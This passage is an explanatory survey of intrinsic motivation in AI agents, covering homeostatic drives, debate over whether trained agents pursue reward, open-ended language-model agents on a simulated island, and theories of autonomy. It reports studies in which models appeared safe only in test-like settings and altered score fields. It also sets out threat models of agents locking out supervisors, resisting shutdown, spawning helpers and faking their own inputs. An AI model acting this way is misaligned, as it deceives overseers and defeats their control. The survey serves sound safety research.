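With the apple at 0.2, the drive is 0.3. Moving the apple to 0.4 lowers the drive to 0.1, and any position beyond 0.5 brings it to zero. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the robot acts to reduce its drives, but here a person's purpose determines where they reach zero. The robot still has to discover which actions and intermediate goals will bring them to zero.

Designing drives that work together is harder. The same apple task has one drive for holding the red apple and another for holding the green one, and each rises again when the robot lets go of that apple. The robot therefore cannot determine from the drives alone when the whole task is finished.

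In tests with deliberately vague requests, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 attempts at stacking cylinders by size, the most complex of three tasks. Most failures came from purposes that were still ambiguous after the conversation. Repeated runs on an ambiguous purpose often produced different drives, and Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask another question when this happens. In a separate test, a robot had to put a cylinder in a box, pressing a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. It consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the practical minimum.

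### Does a trained agent want its reward?

The goals in these systems are explicit and anyone can read them, but most trained policies are networks of numbers with no list of goals inside, and researchers disagree about what such a policy pursues. In slides on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx identifies two competing demands on the idea of reward. Reward has to be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, but it is also supposed to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

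In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that many artificial agents do not seek reward itself. Reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and these need not be about reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza becomes more likely to act on thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", even if they never thought about pleasure. Turner would say an agent wants reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

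Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time the robot puts litter in a bin. The robot later works out that it could press the button itself. Turner argues that if training has made the robot care about litter, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and leave more litter on the floor.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in a room, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected animals for reproductive success without making that their goal.

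Turner limits the argument to agents that learn a policy directly, without planning through a world model. An agent built to LeCun's design searches for the plan with the lowest predicted discomfort, so its signal is its target. According to the discussion thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A directly trained policy might also learn to plan internally, and the training method doesn't prevent it from planning for reward.

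*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But the same considerations apply to related goals, such as a model's aim for its current motives to keep shaping its behaviour after deployment, so simplicity does not favour reward over them.

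### Evidence from agents that learned a stand-in

OpenAI's alignment blog recounts a well-known case. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. During training, at least three different goals would have produced the same behaviour. Other situations can separate them, provided the agent knows what the switch in the last column does:

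| What the agent pursues | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Coin on the left, nearby switch that gives the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| The coin | Runs right | Runs left | Goes to the coin |
| The reward | Runs right | Runs left | Goes to the switch |

The coin agent supports Turner's basic distinction, because it learned to pursue neither the coin nor the reward. It does not show that agents never pursue reward. A simple game-playing agent has no concept of a reward process, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about training, graders and test scores before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he had not analysed this case.

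Language models can learn to exploit how people score them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four controlled environments with loopholes. The models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could access. Their ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved as they exploited the loopholes more. Altering a score looks like a direct attempt to get reward, but a model could copy text out of a habit strengthened by training, without considering the score.

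Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded either one behaviour or its opposite. A model that ignores its grader should behave the same way in both cases. On average, the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 per cent. After training that taught the model to exploit flawed rewards, the shift was 86 per cent. Another model was far more sensitive to the documents at a later stage of training than at an earlier one.

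These results are evidence against any general claim that trained policies are indifferent to reward, but they don't establish that the models want reward for its own sake. A reader commenting on the study argues that the method reveals which authority a model has learned to put first, which could be the grader, the company's leadership or the user. A model might follow its grader because it treats the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what people want.

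The dispute is therefore now about what particular agents have learned to pursue. Turner is right that one cannot tell this from the reward formula, but reinforcement learning can make some language models more responsive to whatever they believe earns reward. This evidence all concerns rewards from outside the agent. To test an intrinsic signal, researchers could train the mapping robot to keep its battery near 80 per cent, then teach it that a switch makes the gauge read 80 without charging the battery. The robot would press the switch if it had learned to pursue the reading, but drive past it if it had learned to pursue the dock.

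## What agents do without a task, and whether it is autonomy

The mapping robot has at least one designed signal behind its behaviour, whether it has learned to pursue its gauge reading or its dock. Researchers have also let language-model agents run with no task and no reward while they acted. The behaviour of these agents is evidence about whether an agent needs an intrinsic signal.

### Thirty hours on an island

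In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers at MIT gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and flat-topped hills, the tallest called the Spire. The agent received a text description of every object and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes, but the agent had to discover this itself.

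Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there, each on its own copy of the island. Every hour, the software cleared each agent's working context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. One file recorded past events, and another knowledge and techniques. A third described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

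The agents set themselves challenges. One placed eight cubes in a circle around a monument and hopped around the circle from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another put a cube on all eleven hills in a single session. A third laid out a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also spent time doing nothing except answering each automatic message with a full stop.

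To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave them four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them to 13 new agents with the same model but empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
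| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The model's weights never changed, so any learning had to be in the files. The researchers confirmed this by deleting single pieces of knowledge from three agents' notes and running each edited agent five times on every task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Another had learned to throw in mid-jump, which sends a block much higher. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the Spire. The researchers had not known the technique would work, because an AI coding assistant had added the rule behind it while writing the simulation.

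False notes did harm in the same way. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Its towers grew taller once the researchers deleted this note. Another agent had written that jumping was useless for climbing and marked the note as "verified". That agent never stood on a raised platform, either in its 30 hours or in the tests.

These comparisons measure the value of experience in general and don't isolate the value of play. Agents that had spent 30 hours practising set tasks or following a scripted tour of the island might have learned as much or more.

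### Ten cycles with a notebook

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, took away the world as well. These agents could only write, store notes and send messages to a human operator. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that started the next one. The prompt told it that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Six models had three runs of ten cycles each, and the 18 runs fell into three patterns:

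- **Projects (seven runs).** An agent using OpenAI's o3 designed a search algorithm modelled on ants, in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it could not run the program, found four bugs by working through the code in its head.
- **Experiments on itself (four runs).** A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, and then switched to predicting only the kind of action it would take.
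- **Philosophy about its own nature (seven runs).** A Claude Opus 4.1 agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after its parts have been replaced, and compared its own identity to a jazz improvisation.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects, and all three with Opus turned to philosophy. If the seven project runs had been distributed at random among the 18, the probability that they would include all six OpenAI runs would have been about 1 in 2,650.

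Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human-written text and does not claim that the agents were self-aware. Another result supports this caution. When the six models rated each agent's level of conscious experience from 1 to 10, the same agent could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it. How eloquently an agent describes its inner life is therefore poor evidence of what motivates it.

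The agents were also less alone than the title suggests. The operator told the Gemini agent that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. After the operator questioned one of its analogies, the Opus agent moved from philosophical comparisons to scientific theories of consciousness.

### Did these agents need a signal?

Neither experiment computed a reward while the agents acted, whereas autotelic systems such as MAGELLAN use an engineered measure of progress to choose their goals. Perhaps a capable enough model needs no dedicated signal, because it has learned from human writing what people find worth doing and can think of something suitable wherever it is. Alternatively, training and the prompt may have already supplied the motivation. Training a language model computes many scores, which leave lasting tendencies in its weights, much as selection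 left Shkolnikov's controllers tending to steer towards food.

The most informative control on the island removed the file that described the agent as curious and cut the added instructions to a bare description of the workspace and interface. Five Opus agents run this way took up much the same range of activities, so the file was not necessary. It was not sufficient either, since five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents had the file and did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground.

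GPT-5.5 is a highly capable model, so general capability does not explain the difference. The companies' different training methods may explain it, but so may the different coding software the agents ran in. In a comparison of Claude models that all used the same software, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of four features of play, such as self-made rules and make-believe. Another Claude model did the scoring without knowing which agent was which.

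The control removed the description of the agents as curious but kept two other prompts. One was the knowledge file's template, which instructed every agent to label untested beliefs as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them, so their experiments are unsurprising. The other was the automatic messages. Before the researchers introduced hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The island agents relied on a timer and a message to get moving again, whereas hunger or boredom rouses a resting animal.

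The agents may also have been guessing what the researchers wanted. In early runs, some inferred from the folders around them that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about its purpose. The researchers then hid the folders, but an agent told to do as it likes on an island full of blocks could still suspect that it is being tested.

On this evidence, an agent can keep finding things to do without computing a signal as it acts, provided that something restarts it. The experiments can't show that this behaviour arises without a signal at any stage, because every model had been through training. Researchers could test this by putting successive versions of one model on the island, from the end of its training on text to the end of its reinforcement learning, with a plain memory file and no automatic messages. If the earliest version that could operate the body played as much as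 the last, training on human writing would be enough to explain the play. If play appeared only in later versions, the rewards used in reinforcement learning would be the more likely source.

### Keeping oneself supplied

*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports that researchers in human-robot interaction have mostly treated autonomy as a single scale of human involvement. The island agents rate high on that scale because nobody directed them for 30 hours, but so does a thermostat that runs for months without help. More demanding accounts differ on whether the agents were autonomous. The agents chose goals, but they did not supply their own energy or keep themselves in existence, and whether they responded to norms is disputed.

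The biologist David McFarland compared animals with robots that must divide their time between several tasks. According to the publisher's synopsis on Blackwell's, a book by McFarland and Bösser defines intelligent behaviour by its outcome, regardless of mechanism. In this tradition, an important outcome is that the robot keeps itself going. In a robotics thesis that draws on how animals forage, Wawerla calls deciding when and where to work or refuel essential to any autonomous mobile robot. A robot that cannot make these decisions depends on whoever controls the charger, even if it chooses its activities freely between charges.

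The island agents fail this test. They had no energy level to monitor, and the researchers paid for the computing, about $8,000 across all the runs. When a model provider's service went down, the agents could do nothing until it came back.

An agent can be self-sufficient without being self-directed, though, and vice versa. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people to breathe but can still decide how to spend the day, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own charger decides very little. Whoever controls an agent's energy supply has power over it, but this does not determine whose goals the agent pursues. *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* therefore considers energy and motivation together, in a simulated robot whose behaviour is constrained by an artificial metabolism.

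### Choosing one's own goals

Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* describes autonomy as a capacity for self-government that lets us regard individuals' thoughts and actions as their own. Some of what the island agents did can arguably be credited to them. Nobody asked them to make a butterfly or a circle of cubes, and thirteen agents with identical instructions developed different habits. Some of these habits probably came from an agent's own experience. For example, the agent that spent most of its time drawing on the ground had wrongly concluded that jumping was useless.

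Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, built a simulated agent to show why choosing goals is not enough for autonomy. The agent caught falling circles and avoided diamonds, or did the reverse, depending on an on-off signal from outside. They then replaced the outside signal with a small oscillating circuit, which switched on or off depending on where it was in its cycle when an object came into view. The agent now caught circles at some times and diamonds at others, so in a simple sense it was setting its own goals, and an observer might have called it capricious.

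But the agent would have behaved the same way if the circuit had sent its signal by remote control from another room. Di Paolo and Iizuka had only replaced a human controller with a tiny mechanical one. They conclude that autonomy depends on how a whole system is organised, so a designer cannot create it by adding a part that selects goals.

This objection is strongest against systems with a separate goal selector. The agent on the island had no separate selector. The same model chose, planned and built each figure, and its notes on the result influenced the next choice. Di Paolo and Iizuka hold that systems without a clear division into parts have the same flaw, but their remote-control test may also exclude systems that are autonomous. If surgeons could connect part of someone's brain to the rest by radio, that person would presumably be no less autonomous than before.

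In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä instead base their objection on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on how an agent came to be the way it is. On this view, a robot could have every capacity that moral agency usually requires, and being engineered would still undermine its autonomy. The island agents' taste for exploring does seem to come largely from their makers. But people do not choose their genes or upbringing either, so anyone who makes this objection has to explain why engineering undermines autonomy more. One possible difference is that a company can aim for particular motives and revise them whenever it likes.

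### Staying in existence

Di Paolo and Iizuka base their own account on living things, defining an autonomous system as a set of processes that "actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions". Each process would run down without the others. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane that holds them together, and they stop if it bursts. This explains why food matters to a cell in a way that a target temperature never matters to a thermostat. They argue that a machine unable to rebuild itself can follow only the laws in its design, however adaptable it is.

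The nearest equivalent on the island was the cycle of reading notes and adding to them. The agent that drew a new figure every hour kept its practice going by reading the list of earlier figures, building one that was missing and recording it. But the notes would have stayed on the disk whatever the agent did, and the software restarted every agent on the hour, so nothing the agents did could end or preserve their existence. Szeider's agents, which also stopped and restarted, never tried to continue beyond their sessions or complained about the interruptions.

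A second simulated robot described by Di Paolo and Iizuka comes closer to their standard. Artificial evolution trained it to approach either of two lights, while keeping its neural activity in one range for light A and in another for light B. When the activity left both ranges, the robot's connections changed until it returned, much as Ashby's homeostat changed its wiring. Over 100 trials with both lights present, the robot first went to B about 25 times, then to A about 35 times, and then switched again. When its preference was firm, it approached the favoured light almost wherever the lights were, but near a switch their positions decided which one it approached. No part of this robot issues instructions, so there is no such part to move to another room. Di Paolo and Iizuka still do not call the robot autonomous, because they fixed the two ranges themselves and the robot's body was never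 in danger of falling apart.

If autonomy is tied to self-maintenance, it is hard to account for people who die for a cause. They act against their own survival, yet few choices look more autonomous. Di Paolo and Iizuka have a possible reply, since they allow that an identity might exist at other levels, such as behaviour or social life, but they leave open whether it could do so without a body that builds itself.

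Researchers could try a version of this on the island by making notes fade unless the agents rewrote them. If an agent put off other activities to save its drawing practice, it would be maintaining something it had started itself. The threat would still come from a rule the researchers wrote, as it did in Yoshida and Man's simulations of energy.

### Standards that are not for sale

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that agency requires treating some standards as boundaries that no benefit can outweigh, and having a mechanism that halts the agent when it is about to cross one. On this account, halting cannot simply be the option with the highest score. It also cannot depend on further reasoning, because a monitor that reasons relies on the same faculties that may have failed and would need its own monitor. Sarma compares the mechanism to a watchdog timer, which resets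 a computer when its software hangs.

Sarma argues that language models trained on human ratings can never meet this requirement, because training combines accuracy, politeness and safety into one number. Such a model would give up 100 points of accuracy to gain 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma's evidence includes models that agree with users' false statements and prompts that get past models' refusals.

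One island agent's behaviour looks like a counterexample. It believed that it had juggled two cubes for 50 cycles, until it noticed that all 50 had taken only 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so its program must have been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, although no one had asked it to check. Sarma replies to cases like this that a good imitation of following norms would look exactly the same. In Sarma's view, outside observation can show that the halting mechanism is absent, but never that it is present. This makes the claim very hard to refute by experiment.

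The argument is weakest where it infers how a model acts from how it was trained. As Turner argued about reward, a trained policy need not pursue the score used to train it. Suppose training has left the mapping robot with a table that sends it to the dock whenever its charge falls below 20 per cent. A bonus for exploring will not change what the robot does at 19 per cent, because bonuses are not an input to the table.

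Sarma accepts a similar point about people, who do not maximise fitness from moment to moment even though evolution selected for it. The same defence seems to cover a trained network once training has stopped, but it shows only that fixed boundaries are possible. Sarma also expects norms to apply in situations that no rule anticipated, whereas a table entry about the battery applies only to the situation it lists.

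The juggling agent gave up nothing of value by being honest. A harder test would be to offer it something it had often sought, such as extra cubes, for leaving a false record uncorrected, and then gradually increase the offer. If the agent weighs its standards against other benefits, it should accept once the offer is large enough. If it refused every offer, repeating the test with unfamiliar activities would show whether it was applying a general standard or had only acquired a habit about juggling.

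## Whether intrinsic signals make agents safer or more dangerous

Intrinsic signals can make an agent stop when it has enough, or give it motives that nobody intended. If the mapping robot's only signal is the gap between its current and target battery charge, it charges and then sits at its dock, where it can do little harm. If the signal instead measures the robot's control over its surroundings, the robot has a reason to gather resources and keep people away from its off switch.

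### Goals that can be finished

Many arguments about dangerous AI begin with an agent that maximises something without limit. In the usual example, a machine told to make paper clips turns everything it can reach into paper clips. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that biological needs have upper limits, since too much food harms an animal just as too little does. Similarly, a machine whose goal was to keep exactly 100 paper clips in a bin would miss its goal with 101. Pihlakas expects bounded goals to lower the stakes of each decision and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions.

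The homeostatic reward equals the fall in drive, so a robot's return can never exceed its current drive. If switching the robot off only ends its rewards, a robot with a drive of 18 loses at most 18, and a fully satisfied robot loses nothing. A robot that earned 2 bits of control at every step would lose 200 with a discount rate of 0.99, and 2,000 with a rate of 0.999. The two losses are in different units, but only the second grows as the robot looks further ahead. The homeostatic limit disappears if designers also penalise the robot for being switched off, which is a risk in Man and Damasio's proposal to make self-preservation a robot's overarching goal.

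An agent with a bounded goal can still go to extremes if it is unsure whether it has reached the goal. Suppose the machine's penalty is the square of its error, and it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted by one clip. Its expected penalty is 0.01. If each recount makes an error ten times less likely, the first lowers the expected penalty by 0.009 and the second by 0.0009. The machine would recount forever unless it were also penalised for effort. A penalty of 0.001 per recount would make it stop after one.

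Critics reply that a lazy agent can build a helper that isn't lazy. After one recount, the agent still has an expected penalty of 0.001. If the effort charge for launching a copy of its software is 0.0005, and the copy itself has no effort charge, the agent gains by launching it. The copy then recounts endlessly or builds a fortress around the bin.

Pihlakas accepts that this could happen and presents bounded goals as necessary but not sufficient for safety. But Pihlakas argues that making a helper has a downside, because the maker is responsible for what the helper does. A well-designed agent would also have several goals, and the helper might damage some of them. Diminishing returns would eventually make guarding the bin a poor use of resources.

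This answer works only if the agent's signal includes the helper's effects. Subtracting 0.001 from the machine's signal for each recount the copy performs would remove the machine's reason to launch the copy. But someone has to write that rule, and making the owner legally liable does not change what the machine computes.

Researchers could test this with software agents that can launch copies of themselves, comparing how often the agents do so when the copies' resource use counts against the original and when it does not. If counting the copies' resource use stopped the launches, even when the agents could hide some of it, Pihlakas's answer would be much stronger.

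### Tests of balance

Pihlakas has also built eight main simulated worlds to test whether agents can balance their goals. In these grids, an agent may eat, drink, collect gold and silver, or get hurt. It senses its food and water levels and receives separate penalties for too little and too much of each. Gold and silver have no upper limit, but their returns can diminish, so the agent should collect both without neglecting its needs. In one world, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and not at all once it is all gone. In another, an agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets a second agent reach the resources. As in Yoshida and Man's coupled drives, the designer builds concern for others into the reward.

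In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map and gave similar problems to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model read a few numbers, including its separate rewards and penalties, and replied with the amounts it would consume. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps per test.

Both models largely succeeded at keeping a single need near its target. With two independent needs, both models sometimes pushed one need far above its target. With two open-ended goals that had diminishing returns, they tended to pursue one and abandon the other. The table gives examples of failed runs.

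| Model | Test | Start of the failure | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Two needs | Step 42 | One need 227 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini | Two needs | Step 8, accelerating from step 31 | One need 10,978 above its target |
| GPT-4o mini | Two needs | Step 67 | One need 131 above its target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two open-ended goals | Step 11 | Totals of 1,076 and 154 |
| GPT-4o mini | Two open-ended goals, with a hint to balance them | Step 6 | Totals of 125 and 1,105 |

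The starting points are approximate. In the third run, the need was already 48 above its target at step 62.

The rewards did not encourage this behaviour. At step 99 of the second run, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units, which earned 325 points but incurred a penalty of about 110,000. Claude's last ten units added about 0.9 to its reward, but would have added 6.3 if spent on the neglected goal. Claude also incurred a penalty of 460 for imbalance at that step.

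Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their logs but did not calculate an overall failure rate, so the examples do not show how common these failures are. Some runs went well throughout, and many went well for tens of steps before failing. The models failed with plenty of room left in their context. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that the models usually did not recover once they had failed. The test makes recovery slow, because a model can raise a need but not lower it. If random changes reduced the need by an average of one unit per step, as they did in the single-need test, an excess of 227 would take more than 200 steps to disappear. The models' clearer mistake was that they kept raising the need when it was already too high.

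GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake in a test of harvesting a renewable resource. Once the stock had reached its maximum of 20, the model repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units, although it could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock. A hidden tendency to maximise would not explain this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models copy the pattern of their own recent answers, and this explanation fits both kinds of failure better.

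Showing the model only its current state would test this, since the tasks do not require the history. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the likely cause. The test also needs repeating on current models, which are far more capable than these two.

Neither model had been trained on the bounded rewards, so the failures show that describing a limit in a prompt does not reliably enforce it. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* proposes training on rewards with target ranges and diminishing returns. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on these rewards and another on their plain sum, then comparing the two over runs much longer than those in training.

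### A few lasting wants

The failed runs often began well, so the models seem to have understood the task but stopped acting on that understanding. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly distinguishes knowing from caring. By Zador's definition, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes what it does. Zador's example is a security incident in which AI agents continued an attack they knew was wrong.

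Zador suggests learning from animal brains, in which a small set of wants keeps control over a much larger cognitive system. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the cortex learns from experience and starts out able to learn almost anything. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, guides that learning with rules that evolution has largely fixed. Language models, in contrast, learn mostly from text, and only a final round of training rewards helpful and harmless behaviour. The Transmitter calls this a veneer that can easily be stripped away.

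The brain is good evidence that a few simple signals can influence a large learning system throughout its life. It is weaker evidence that those signals will keep serving their original purpose. Hunger helped our ancestors survive when food was scarce, but it leads many people to overeat when food is cheap. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, but contraception lets people satisfy it without reproducing. A designer who copied this arrangement could end up with an agent that has a lasting drive toward the wrong goal.

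*New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* also divides the brain into large-scale learning algorithms and specific evolved reflexes, but treats the safe use of such a system as an open technical problem. Zador's argument is about making a desire last, which is a separate task from choosing one that remains safe in unfamiliar circumstances.

Researchers could test the claim about durability by giving two agents the same concern, such as not damaging other people's files. One agent would acquire it in a final round of training, and the other from a separate, fixed signal present throughout learning. Researchers would then train both on tasks that rewarded damaging files and measure how much training it took to remove the concern. If the concern from the fixed signal lasted no longer, the comparison with hunger would be much weaker. A second test, with new kinds of damage that the signal's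 designers had not listed, would show whether the concern also generalised.

### Control and power

A signal for control has no stopping point, unlike hunger, which fades once an animal has eaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would benefit from many of the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. As Quanta Magazine explains, Bostrom also assumes in his argument for catastrophe that researchers will soon create a superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people in virtually every domain.

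In Bostrom's argument, a paper-clip maker seeks a factory because it helps make more clips. An agent that maximises its own empowerment has power as its goal, so it doesn't need to discover that power is useful. It seeks whatever increases the number of outcomes it can reliably bring about, and it has no further purpose by which it could judge that it has enough.

An agent that maximizes empowerment has a specific reason to resist some kinds of oversight. In an open cell, the mapping robot has four reliable moves and 2 bits of empowerment. If a supervisor halts half of its moves at random, its empowerment falls to 1 bit, as it would on a dusty floor. The robot can regain the lost bit by locking the supervisor out. If the supervisor instead always blocks the move north, the robot can still stay put or go in any of three directions. These four outcomes keep its empowerment at 2 bits, so it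 would gain none by evading the rule. A permanent shutdown leaves only one outcome, so empowerment falls to 0 bits even if the shutdown is predictable.

The danger depends on what the agent can measure and predict. A robot that predicts only one step ahead will not plan to disable a switch that someone might press tomorrow. Ji and colleagues' Crafter agents measured only their inventory, so influence over a person would have counted only if it affected what the agents carried.

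Empowerment rises slowly because each extra bit requires twice as many reliable outcomes. Going from 1,000 outcomes to 2,000 adds one bit, the same as going from 4 to 8. If the designer also penalises harm, further expansion may soon stop being worth the penalty. But without a cap on the signal, more control always has some value.

Researchers could measure this effect by adding a supervisor who sometimes pauses the agents in a world like Crafter, then varying how predictable the pauses are and whether the empowerment reward has a cap. Agents rewarded for empowerment should interfere with random pauses more than with predictable ones. Agents with a homeostatic reward would be a useful comparison, because they would also have a reason to interfere if a pause stopped them from eating when hungry. If all the agents interfered equally, the problem would come from pursuing goals in general rather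 than from seeking control.

### Curiosity without concern

A curious agent has no reason to seize control unless it learns something by doing so, but it also has no reason to be careful. Suppose the mapping robot can either inspect a cell for 1 bit of information or block a doorway to see how an approaching person reacts. If the person might react in any of eight equally likely ways, blocking the doorway yields 3 bits, so a robot that maximises information gain will block it.

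An agent rewarded for gaining information would have less incentive to explore people's reactions if everyone reacted in the same way, but people differ and change their habits, so they can remain informative for longer than walls. The reward formula does not account for whether people mind this exploration.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe a broader problem with robots that novelty, surprise or growing competence drive to find new goals. In effect, such a robot's task is to learn as much as possible, so its designers cannot fully anticipate what it will learn. The same freedom can be useful when a task is vague or a building unfamiliar.

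The argument assumes that no other signal or rule restrains the robot. A penalty for blocking doors would solve the example above, but designers can penalise only the disturbances they think of or can describe in general terms. In a simulated home, researchers could offer a curious agent equally informative experiments on objects and on people, penalise several known ways of disturbing people, and measure how often the agent disturbed people in other ways.

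### Altering the signal

Any agent that can change its own inputs may be able to satisfy its signal without changing the world. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem using an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. They compared idealised agents that sought reward, a set goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Only the knowledge seeker behaved entirely as intended, because invented observations teach it nothing about the outside world.

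Applied to the signals that researchers use, the same idea leads to very different results:

| Signal | What the agent could put in the box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic reward | A battery reading at its set point | The measured deficit disappears |
| Confidence in predictions | A blank screen that never changes | Predictions are perfect |
| Prediction error | Random noise | Surprise never ends |
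| Empowerment | Any of a million patterns, chosen at will | Control of about 20 bits |
| Information gain about the outside world | Nothing that helps | No reward |

One of the most vulnerable signals and the most resistant one are therefore both forms of curiosity. Empowerment is vulnerable because it measures the agent's control over its own observations, and the box gives the agent complete control over them.

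An agent that deceives itself could still be dangerous, even though a robot that deceived itself about its battery would soon run flat. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, a reward seeker with a delusion box would act like an agent whose only task was to survive. It could collect perfect rewards only while it was running, so it would have a reason to protect itself from anyone who might switch it off.

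The argument assumes that the agent knows what the box does and chooses actions by the signal it expects to receive. An agent that judged plans by the real charge its world model predicted would have no reason to fake the reading. A directly trained policy might not pursue its reward at all. Language models that learn to give every question the same answer already satisfy a confidence reward without solving problems, though they do this through their answers rather than by changing how the reward is computed.

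BioBlue does not test for tampering, because its models can change their internal levels only by consuming resources. Researchers could extend the battery test, in which a switch fakes the reading, to two planning agents. One would score plans by the predicted reading and the other by the predicted actual charge. If both agents tampered, scoring plans by the charge instead of the reading would not prevent tampering. If only the first did, the danger would come from how the agent evaluates its plans, which designers can change.

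### Rewarding a person's control instead

One proposed remedy for power-seeking is to reward an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. A robot that moves a box out of a doorway earns a reward because the person can now go to more places. It does not have to guess which room the person wants, and a wrong guess could lead it to help with the wrong task.

Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this approach in 2020 by using a simplified measure of empowerment to help people pilot a simulated lunar lander. In 2025, Evan Ellis and colleagues applied a related idea to a coding assistant, which learned to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a meaningful choice to make. In their study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. These results support using the method to help one person at a time with a well-defined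 activity.

When other people are present, an assistant can increase its user's options by taking away someone else's. Suppose a robot's user and a bystander can each reach four rooms, which gives each of them 2 bits of empowerment. By moving a cupboard, the robot can give the user access to eight rooms but confine the bystander to one. This raises the user's empowerment to 3 bits and lowers the bystander's to 0. A robot that counts only the user's empowerment would move the cupboard, while one that adds the two together would not, because the total falls from 4 bits to 3.

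In 2025, Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner found in two-person simulations that an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment could sharply reduce the other person's influence and rewards. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment reduced the harm, but the user then earned less. Doing so also requires someone to decide how much weight to give each person.

Maximising a person's options can fail even when an assistant helps only that person. Someone who wants to sit in a quiet room at the end of a corridor has less empowerment there than at a junction, so the assistant may discourage the visit. People also choose to give up options, for example by locking a medicine cabinet or committing to a job. If the empowerment calculation includes what a person can do with the assistant's help, the assistant may get more reward by making itself indispensable than by teaching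 the person to manage alone.

A useful experiment would compare an empowerment-based assistant with one that asks people what they want. Some of the people's goals would require opening up options, and others would require closing them off. The experiment would also include a bystander whom neither assistant is instructed to help. Researchers could then remove the assistants and see how well people managed. If the empowerment-based assistant helped people reach goals that require closing off options, without harming the bystander or making people dependent on it, that would be much stronger support for it than a higher empowerment score.

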